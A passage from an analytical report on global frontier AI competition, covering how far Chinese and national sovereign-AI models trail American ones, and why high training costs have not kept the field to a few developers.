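People who see China as a full rival can point to what customers choose. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and much cheaper, and found that the top five models on OpenRouter at one point in July were all Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 20 per cent to 48 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Evli, a Finnish asset manager. However, OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to compare prices, so its data is a poor guide to demand among large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

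On Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 onwards was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but by this index it did not.

But the gap may be narrowing. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed by an average of four months in Epoch AI's figures for early 2026. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the previous version four to seven months behind on its own cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that that version of GLM was probably the best open model at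 its release but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In Amazon's December comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best closed model on one programming test but performed far worse than it on very long tasks. Evli notes that developers may design models with popular benchmarks in mind, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in everyday work.

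Still, the lag is shorter than the difference in resources would suggest. Rhodium Group puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 per cent of America's. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and progress depended only on compute, a developer with 15 to 20 per cent of the frontier's compute would be 12 to 14 months behind. Efficient designs like DeepSeek's, rented chips and distillation probably explain much of why the actual lag is shorter. DeepSeek also devotes more than 70 per cent of its compute to training, which a company with as many users as OpenAI could not easily do.

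Chinese developers in late 2026 are therefore better described as close followers, at least in capability, though they are already full rivals in the market for cheap models. Their shortage of chips has not stopped them from following, but some of the methods that help them follow, especially distillation, cannot take them into the lead.

The shortage also depends on US export decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is about 37 times what Epoch AI found at Horinger. With that many chips, Chinese developers could attempt training runs as large as the biggest American ones.

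## National AI model efforts outside the United States and China

Few other countries have companies as rich as Alibaba or Amazon, so efforts to build large models there have depended more on governments. Since 2023, many governments have announced programmes for what they call "sovereign AI". A few aim to rival the world's best models, but most have goals that a country can reach with a much weaker model or without training one at all.

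### What governments mean by sovereign AI

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing power, safety controls and the adaptation of models. The degree of autonomy varies, as one country might train its own models on domestic machines while another runs a foreign model on terms it has negotiated. *Sovereign AI* (2025) warns that a country that insists on too much independence may cut itself off from the shared research and software that make AI useful.

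States use the term "AI sovereignty" for very different policies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists, among others, rules that keep data inside the country, national cloud services and multilingual models. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted it to governments since 2023, and *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a McKinsey projection that the market for sovereign AI could reach $600 billion by 2030.

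Governments have four main aims that differ widely in cost, and the most expensive is matching the frontier. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the strategic argument for trying: AI agents will become an instrument of national power as they improve, and countries without their own will have to accept the risks of relying on foreign suppliers.

Most pretraining text is in English, but a developer can adapt an existing open-weight model to a language such as Arabic or Hindi by training it further in that language. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch. The leading models are also getting better at such languages, which weakens the case for a separate national model.

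A government that mainly wants to keep data and control at home needs a model it can run on its own servers. Any good open-weight model will do, including a Chinese one, though the country still depends on the foreign developer for the next version.

A country with a data centre can own computing power without developing a model, and can rent the chips to foreign developers. American companies design nearly all the best chips, so the country needs US permission to fill its data centres with them.

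### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates came closer to the frontier in 2023 than it has since. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B that September. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twelve times as much as GPT-3. The institute then turned to smaller models that are cheap to run. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model had 34 billion.

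G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, has worked on both language models and computing power. In 2023 it built Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the American chipmaker Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. That December MBZUAI released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. G42's biggest commitment is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre whose main user is to be OpenAI.

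Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, models and applications. That August, Humain put ALLaM, its 34-billion-parameter Arabic model, into a chatbot. Its plans for computing power are more ambitious, with a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. It agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with the American company xAI in November 2025 and invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026. Humain has therefore done more to support xAI than to become a rival frontier developer itself.

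### India, Japan and Switzerland

India's government approved its AI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to *Sovereign AI*. The mission subsidises chips for Indian developers and supports Bhashini, a translation service for a country with 22 officially recognised languages. The government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters. The models are meant mainly to work well and cheaply in Indian languages.

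Japan's industry ministry has subsidised computing for model developers since 2024 through a programme called GENIAC, which gave small sums to many companies. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a more concentrated plan, under which the government would provide about ¥1 trillion (over $6 billion) over five years to help a new company, involving SoftBank and the startup Preferred Networks, build a trillion-parameter model.

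Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus as a public research project with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text covered more than a thousand languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. The developers published the data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can inspect everything that went into the model. Apertus met its own standards of openness and legality, but it was never close to the frontier. Training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable model.

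### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023 by researchers from DeepMind and Meta, is the strongest private developer in Europe. It raised €3 billion from investors including Samsung in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

Its newest model, Mistral Large 4, appeared in preview on 6 October, and Mistral published the weights on 29 October. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, describes a mixture of experts with about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and 商傳媒 reports that this took about two months. These chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so at a quarter of their peak speed the run used roughly

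3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The true figure could be twice as high if Mistral calculated mostly with 8-bit numbers. This is about as much compute as Thinking Machines used for Inkling, and a fortieth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

Mistral sells customers control over its models as much as capability. The company describes Large 4 as a model that customers can adapt and run on their own machines, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, says Mistral is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A hospital or a defence ministry might accept a weaker model for this reason. But LeMagIT (2026), in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois*, considers the cost of running the model its biggest weakness, which matters most to the customers who run it themselves.

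### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere was founded in Toronto in 2019, two years before Anthropic. One of its founders, Aidan Gomez, helped invent the transformer. The company sells its Command models to businesses and governments, which can install them on their own computers, and it has never had a mass-market chatbot. In 2024, Canada's government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power.

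Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg the same year, was once Germany's main hope for a frontier model. It announced a funding package of more than $500 million in 2023, but its revenue that year was less than €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The company has since given up frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement on 16 September 2026, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The merger still needed regulators' approval when they signed (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, will invest €500 million and supply computing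 power through its cloud business. It is building a data centre in Germany that can hold 100,000 AI chips. A consortium backed by the Canadian government may provide a further $3 billion (ServerNews, 2026, *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии*).

The merger gives Cohere money, chips and German customers, but not a second frontier research team, because Aleph Alpha had already stopped doing frontier research. Cohere's recurring revenue was $240 million a year, so the reported price was more than eighty times that. Investors were paying that much because they expected demand from governments and regulated industries, which care about where their data goes.

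### South Korea's competition

South Korea has gone furthest in organising a national effort to build frontier AI models. In June 2025 the government began a contest for teams of companies to build models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. The prize was mainly access to chips. The government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage.

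In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated two teams from its competition to develop national AI models. Naver, which had built the first known GPT-3-like model outside OpenAI, lost its place because its entry reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government wanted models developed independently. NC AI scored too low. The government then changed its rules to admit another team, led by the startup Motif Technologies.

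Motif was out again by August. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, explains how the best-scoring model could lose. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to

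16 × 25 ÷ 100 = 4 points

The highest and lowest teams were five points apart in user evaluations alone. The science ministry said Motif's model was technically outstanding but less useful in practice.

Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the public tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which produces the index, to check. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). The three remaining teams were each to receive chip time worth about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) over six months. That is a useful sum for a startup, but Anthropic spent more than that on research computing every three days in 2025.

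By October the Korean government had concluded that the contest could not produce a frontier model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that officials asked the competing companies what they would need, and the companies said the country would have to pool its resources to compete at the frontier. The vice-minister in charge also said competition had entered a new phase after the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April.

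South Korea's new project is to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of public money, in return for shares. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Private companies must match the government's investment. The funding depends on the 2027 budget, and the government could choose a lead developer as early as February, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

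South Korea's existing sovereign AI model contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but it will focus on models for particular industries. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both this track and a separate one for a frontier model, since companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful frontier model over an industry-specific one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal more clearly, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

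### How far behind the models are

Artificial Analysis scored the Korean models in August on version 4.1.1 of its index, and Mistral's Large 4 in October on version 4.3.2. Large 4's score of 38 is lower than Motif 3's, but this does not mean that it is a worse model, because the versions differ. Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China on the October version, according to Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

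The Korean models were also far behind the best Chinese ones. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a good personal computer, scored 52 on the index, five points more than Motif 3.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 on 27 October, three weeks after the preview of Mistral Large 4. The table shows some of the results. Mistral's score comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article written by AI agents.

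| Model | Country | Score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 | 86% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 55% |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 25 | 43% |

Opus 5.5 also scored 58 on the previous version, so changing the tests widened Mistral's gap from 20 points to 33. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the new index. The older one relied more on public tests, which may have inflated the scores of open-weight models. The new version also has more of the long scientific and programming tasks on which these models are weak, so the drop does not prove that anyone tuned a model to the old tests.

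South Korea's 95 per cent target would require a score of about 55 on this index. Only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached that score, and Google's strongest model fell short of it.

### National budgets and the EU's gigafactories

Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, roughly twice what South Korea has set aside for its whole frontier project. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. At that rate, South Korea's funding would last about a month, or two with the matching private investment, and the budget for India's AI Mission would last ten days.

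The comparison with Anthropic's spending is a little unfair, because much of that spending goes to answering customers' questions, and a government can train a model without serving a billion people. South Korea is also spending on more than one project. President Lee Jae Myung's 2027 budget includes 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). A fund financed by the state and private investors will put more than 10 trillion won into AI-related industries (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*, 2026). But most of this money will not go into training a frontier model.

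The European Union has chosen to fund computing power and leave companies to build the models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", very large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission offered €10 billion of public funding and hoped to attract €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). However, Stan (2026) found in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had been committed and that the chips would still be American.

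The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, restated the €30 billion plan in November. She said the gigafactories would give European companies the computing power to develop advanced models, and estimated that technological sovereignty as a whole would take at least €500 billion, according to *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would buy about 0.9 gigawatts across all seven sites, slightly less than the one gigawatt that Thinking Machines Lab alone plans to use. Each site could still support a serious attempt at a large model. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s and ran at a quarter of their peak speed, 100,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in under eight months. Current chips would need about three months. But this would require giving one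 developer the whole site, which is politically difficult when 27 countries helped to fund it.

### New rivals or capable followers

The best reason to expect real rivals is that governments do not need to make a profit. A venture investor may give up on a laboratory that trails the leaders, but a government that fears dependence on foreign AI has a reason to keep funding one. European officials worry that foreign suppliers could use their technology as a weapon, and each new American advance adds to the fear of dependence, as Claude Mythos did in Seoul. The national efforts have also shown that developers can enter the field for moderate sums. Motif had a small research team, and Mistral trained a trillion-parameter model with fewer than 4,000 chips.

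So far, though, these efforts look more like followers than frontier rivals. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build frontier models, the makers of Falcon turned to smaller models, and Cohere sells to customers who value control more than raw capability. G42 and Humain are building most of their data centres for, or with, American developers. Several programmes have goals they can meet without matching the leading models, such as good Hindi or a transparent training set. South Korea is an exception because it has stated a frontier aim and set aside billions of dollars for it, but even there, Nam says the new project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models.

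Developers that trail the leaders can still be useful to their home countries. Engineers who have trained a large model are better at judging, adapting and running other people's models, and a domestic alternative gives a government some bargaining power over foreign suppliers. But these developers are not much of a check on the leaders. One that starts from Qwen depends on Alibaba continuing to share its models, and one whose model scores less than half as high as the leader's on difficult tasks is unlikely to stop the leader from pulling away.

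### What would make a follower a contender

To compete at the frontier, a single team would need far more computing power. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips and would need about 150,000 of the same chips to match Grok 4's training run in two months. South Korea's 10,000 Vera Rubin chips are faster, but even if each did the work of ten H100s, together they would provide only a seventeenth of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

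A single purchase of compute would not be enough, because frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. A government would have to keep increasing its budget at a rate few parliaments would accept, or the developer it backs would need enough paying customers to finance the growth. Mistral and Cohere have customers, which gives them an advantage over a purely public project, but their income is still a tiny fraction of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

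Better methods could make up for some of the missing compute, as they did for DeepSeek. Chinese developers also had a large domestic market, several rich technology companies and many engineers who moved between laboratories. No single country outside the United States and China has all of these, although the European Union might if its members concentrated their money on one or two developers. They would also need secure access to American chips. The clearest sign of a contender would be a model that scored within a few points of the leaders on private tests, followed by another that did so the next year.

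## Why high costs did not keep the field to a few companies

New developers have continued to enter frontier AI since 2023, even though training costs have risen steeply. When budgets must grow several-fold a year, a market would normally be left with very few companies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted that the market for the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply all the customers more cheaply than several could.

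### The argument for concentration

The argument starts with costs that do not depend on the number of customers. A developer trains a model once and can then sell as many answers as its chips can produce. If F is the fixed cost, Q the quantity sold and v the cost of serving each unit, then

average cost = F/Q + v

In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, and had $4.5 billion in revenue. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost $0.91 in research compute and $0.60 in inference, or $1.51 in total. With the same research budget, the total would fall to $0.69 if sales were ten times as large and rise to $9.71 if they were a tenth as large. At the same price, a big company can therefore make money while a small company with an equally good model loses it.

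The same model can also serve many different markets at little extra cost. Vipra and Korinek noted that a single producer would be cheapest, because companies that train similar models each pay for the same work.

Newcomers also have to compete for scarce inputs. Chip factories take years to build. Few engineers have worked on frontier models, and Vipra and Korinek expected them to want a large pay rise before joining a weaker company. The big technology companies hold private data that could improve a model, such as emails and search histories. The leading companies had also become more secretive. For example, OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's size or design.

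Vipra and Korinek predicted intense competition, rather than monopoly, behind the frontier, because companies can build weaker models with older chips and less specialised engineers. Their argument was more about the difficulty of matching the leading models than the difficulty of entering the market.

### How fast training costs rose

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when released. Chips keep some value after a training run, so the researchers counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. They assumed a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better ones come onto the market.

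By this measure, the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4's final run was the most expensive, at $40 million. If the trend continued, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, and Cottier and colleagues thought only the best-funded organisations could afford that.

Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up an estimated 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of four models, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent. OpenAI credited 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4.

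Costs have since kept up with the trend or exceeded it. Renting the chips for Grok 4's 2025 training run would have cost about $1.1 billion, on the chip assumptions used earlier for a 100-billion-parameter model. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give figures about twice as high as their own method, which would therefore give perhaps $0.6 billion. The trend from GPT-4 implies about $0.3 billion for that date.

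The total amount that the leading developers spend on compute has grown even faster.

| Developer | 2023 ($ billion) | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 6.8 | 16.3 | about 50 (planned) |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.8 | nearly 40 (annual rate, third quarter) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figures for 2023 and 2026 are from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony, according to Epoch AI.

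Vipra and Korinek were right that fixed costs would be very high, but developers found ways to postpone them, share them or avoid some of them.

### Renting chips, even from competitors

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run. A developer can instead rent hardware for a few months, after which the owner has to find the next customer.

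Renting also gave newcomers access to chips they could not have bought. According to Vipra and Korinek, Nvidia used its control over scarce chips to help young cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and this made the cloud market more competitive. Developers also rent from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on compute in 2025. A developer whose models have fallen behind can therefore earn money by renting chips to a rival that is ahead.

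But renting is less secure at this scale. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either side can end the agreements with SpaceX, xAI's parent, on 90 days' notice. The hourly price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Smaller cloud companies may not deliver what they promised. The analyst Nick Patience notes that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with one of them, Lambda, because it missed a deadline for a lease. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on money that the supplier, Nscale, has not yet raised.

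### How a cloud company's investment comes back

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer is often funding future purchases of its own services. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, it also gained the right to be OpenAI's only cloud provider for training and running models, according to Vipra and Korinek.

OpenAI's cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 came to $23.1 billion. It later added suppliers besides Microsoft, chiefly Oracle and CoreWeave. But even if Microsoft received only half of the money, that was about $11.6 billion, more than it had invested in OpenAI.

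Microsoft's profit is smaller than its revenue because it has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. If OpenAI spent $8 billion of the $10 billion at Microsoft, and each dollar of computing cost Microsoft 60 cents to provide, Microsoft would keep $3.2 billion after those costs.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | 10.0 |
| Cloud revenue from OpenAI | 8.0 |
| Cost of providing the computing | 4.8 |
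| Profit on the computing | 3.2 |
| Investment minus that profit | 6.8 |

Microsoft would then have a $10 billion stake for a net cost of $6.8 billion. The discount is real only if OpenAI would otherwise have gone to another cloud company, or could not have afforded the computing at all. If Microsoft could have sold the same computing to someone else at the same price, it gained nothing extra. This objection is serious when chips are scarce, but a large customer with years of growing demand also makes building new data centres less risky.

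Cloud companies can also earn money by reselling the developer's models. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI received only 20 per cent of the revenue. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on such sales, which came to $360 million in 2025.

These deals made it reasonable for a cloud company to fund a developer that might never lead the field, so more developers could afford to compete. But the deals also left many of them dependent on the same few data centre owners. In return, Vipra and Korinek noted, exclusive contracts helped developers through shortages of cloud servers.

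### Methods, open weights and distillation

Secrecy protected the leading companies less than it first seemed to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observed that OpenAI had explained how it built GPT-2 but published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. They expected new methods to spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. Employees did take methods to new companies, but DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also published their own methods in detail.

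Open weights let a company skip pretraining. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. A developer that wants to keep charging high prices therefore has to improve its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

Distillation can save most of the cost of post-training. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the answers token by token. Suppose it collects 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, these four billion tokens cost $40,000. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $5,400 at the same chip prices as before. But the follower first needs a capable base model. If it can't download one, pretraining it would cost about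 $13.5 million.

Since 2023, people have disagreed about how much ability a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. That year, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small version of Meta's LLaMA, on the outputs of an OpenAI model. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that small models like this could approach the abilities of large ones, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting defence against competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, citing later research in which such "imitation models" answered general questions much like the originals but lacked their breadth and depth.

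Distillation has worked better for reasoning. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning brought the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition to 47.0 per cent, while training on examples generated by the much larger R1 brought it to 72.6 per cent. Mathematics suits distillation because a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. The result is consistent with the earlier research, since the Qwen model learned a well-defined skill that its base model was already prepared for.

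A leading company can make its model harder to copy by hiding the intermediate reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but it must still show customers the final answers.

### Why large sales did not settle the competition

Average cost can also fall only so far as sales grow, which helps smaller companies. At the 2025 rate, Anthropic would spend $0.60 on inference for each dollar of revenue, however much it sold. For ordinary software, that cost is close to zero. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that every new customer adds to the computing bill, and that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand to expect.

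A shortage of chips makes it harder to enter the market, but it can also prevent the leader from taking the whole market, because it leaves dissatisfied customers for competitors to win. In a November 2026 survey that Patience cites, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini.

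### Investors who paid for the losses

Investors covered years of losses, so companies with high costs and few sales did not soon run out of money, as they should have under the argument for concentration. In late 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on $4.5 billion of revenue. In November 2026 it raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion.

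Lenders also contributed. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reported that a group including the investment companies Apollo and Blackstone and the chip designer Broadcom was seeking about $35 billion to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity.

Observers disagree about how long this financing can continue. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding frontier compute. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) found in October that lenders were growing noticeably more fearful.

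Both views can be right, because some companies can raise money more easily than others. Anthropic's share sale supports Hutcheson's view of the leaders. CoreWeave, however, would have had to pay high interest on new borrowing in November, when its unsecured bonds yielded around 15 per cent. If lenders become more cautious, smaller cloud companies and the developers that depend on them will probably suffer first, which would make the field more concentrated.

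### How cheaper computing helps both followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling costs bring more competitors without necessarily bringing them level with the leaders. Hardware converts an investment i into a number of operations, and algorithms convert those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same investment also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. This effect also benefits the richest developer, which can keep its lead while everyone else improves.

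The price of using AI, for example, has fallen rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Suppose that three organisations can pay up to $10, $1 and $0.10 for each answer, and that a new level of quality costs $10. With a 13-fold annual fall, the second organisation has to wait

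ln(10) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.90 years

or about eleven months. The third has to wait about 22 months. By the time the second can afford the original level, however, the first can spend its $10 on answers that would have cost $100 at the start. If their budgets stay the same, the second organisation remains eleven months behind.

The fall is also faster at first, at 75-fold a year for a newly reached score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the second organisation would probably wait less than eleven months. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten frontier developers less than it seems, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

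But these figures measure what it costs to use AI, not to train it, and using an OpenAI model cheaply doesn't make someone a rival to OpenAI. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, also objected that prices may be low partly because investors are covering the developers' losses.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the fall in training costs with an older example from image recognition. Training a model to correctly identify 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. If language models followed the same trend, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 21 months behind, nearly twice as long as in the example for users.

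The leader's budget is also growing. Suppose two developers start level, and one keeps its training budget constant while the other raises it 2.4-fold a year, as in Cottier and colleagues' trend. After a year, the first can do the equivalent of 3.8 times as much training as at the start, and the second about 9 times as much. The second developer reached 3.8 times after a little over seven months, so the first is almost five months behind. After two years, it is nearly ten months behind.

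Followers can catch up if better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so further spending on that task brings almost no benefit. But in stock trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep a large advantage there.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

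If scarce chips had produced a near-monopoly, one or two developers would have most of the chips. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using for research and inference in December 2025. The last column compares those estimates with Epoch's central estimate of all the AI compute then operating worldwide, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
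|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | – | 38% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI also concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other developers, open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or generate images, among other uses. The conclusion assumes that companies take three months to install new chips. If they take six, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

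The compute was also spread quite evenly among the five developers, so none had monopolised the chips. The sum of their squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was the same as it would be for about 4.5 developers with equal shares.

Compute could still become concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their own compute every year while the total tripled, they would have 40 per cent in about two and a half years and around 80 per cent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic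 growth.

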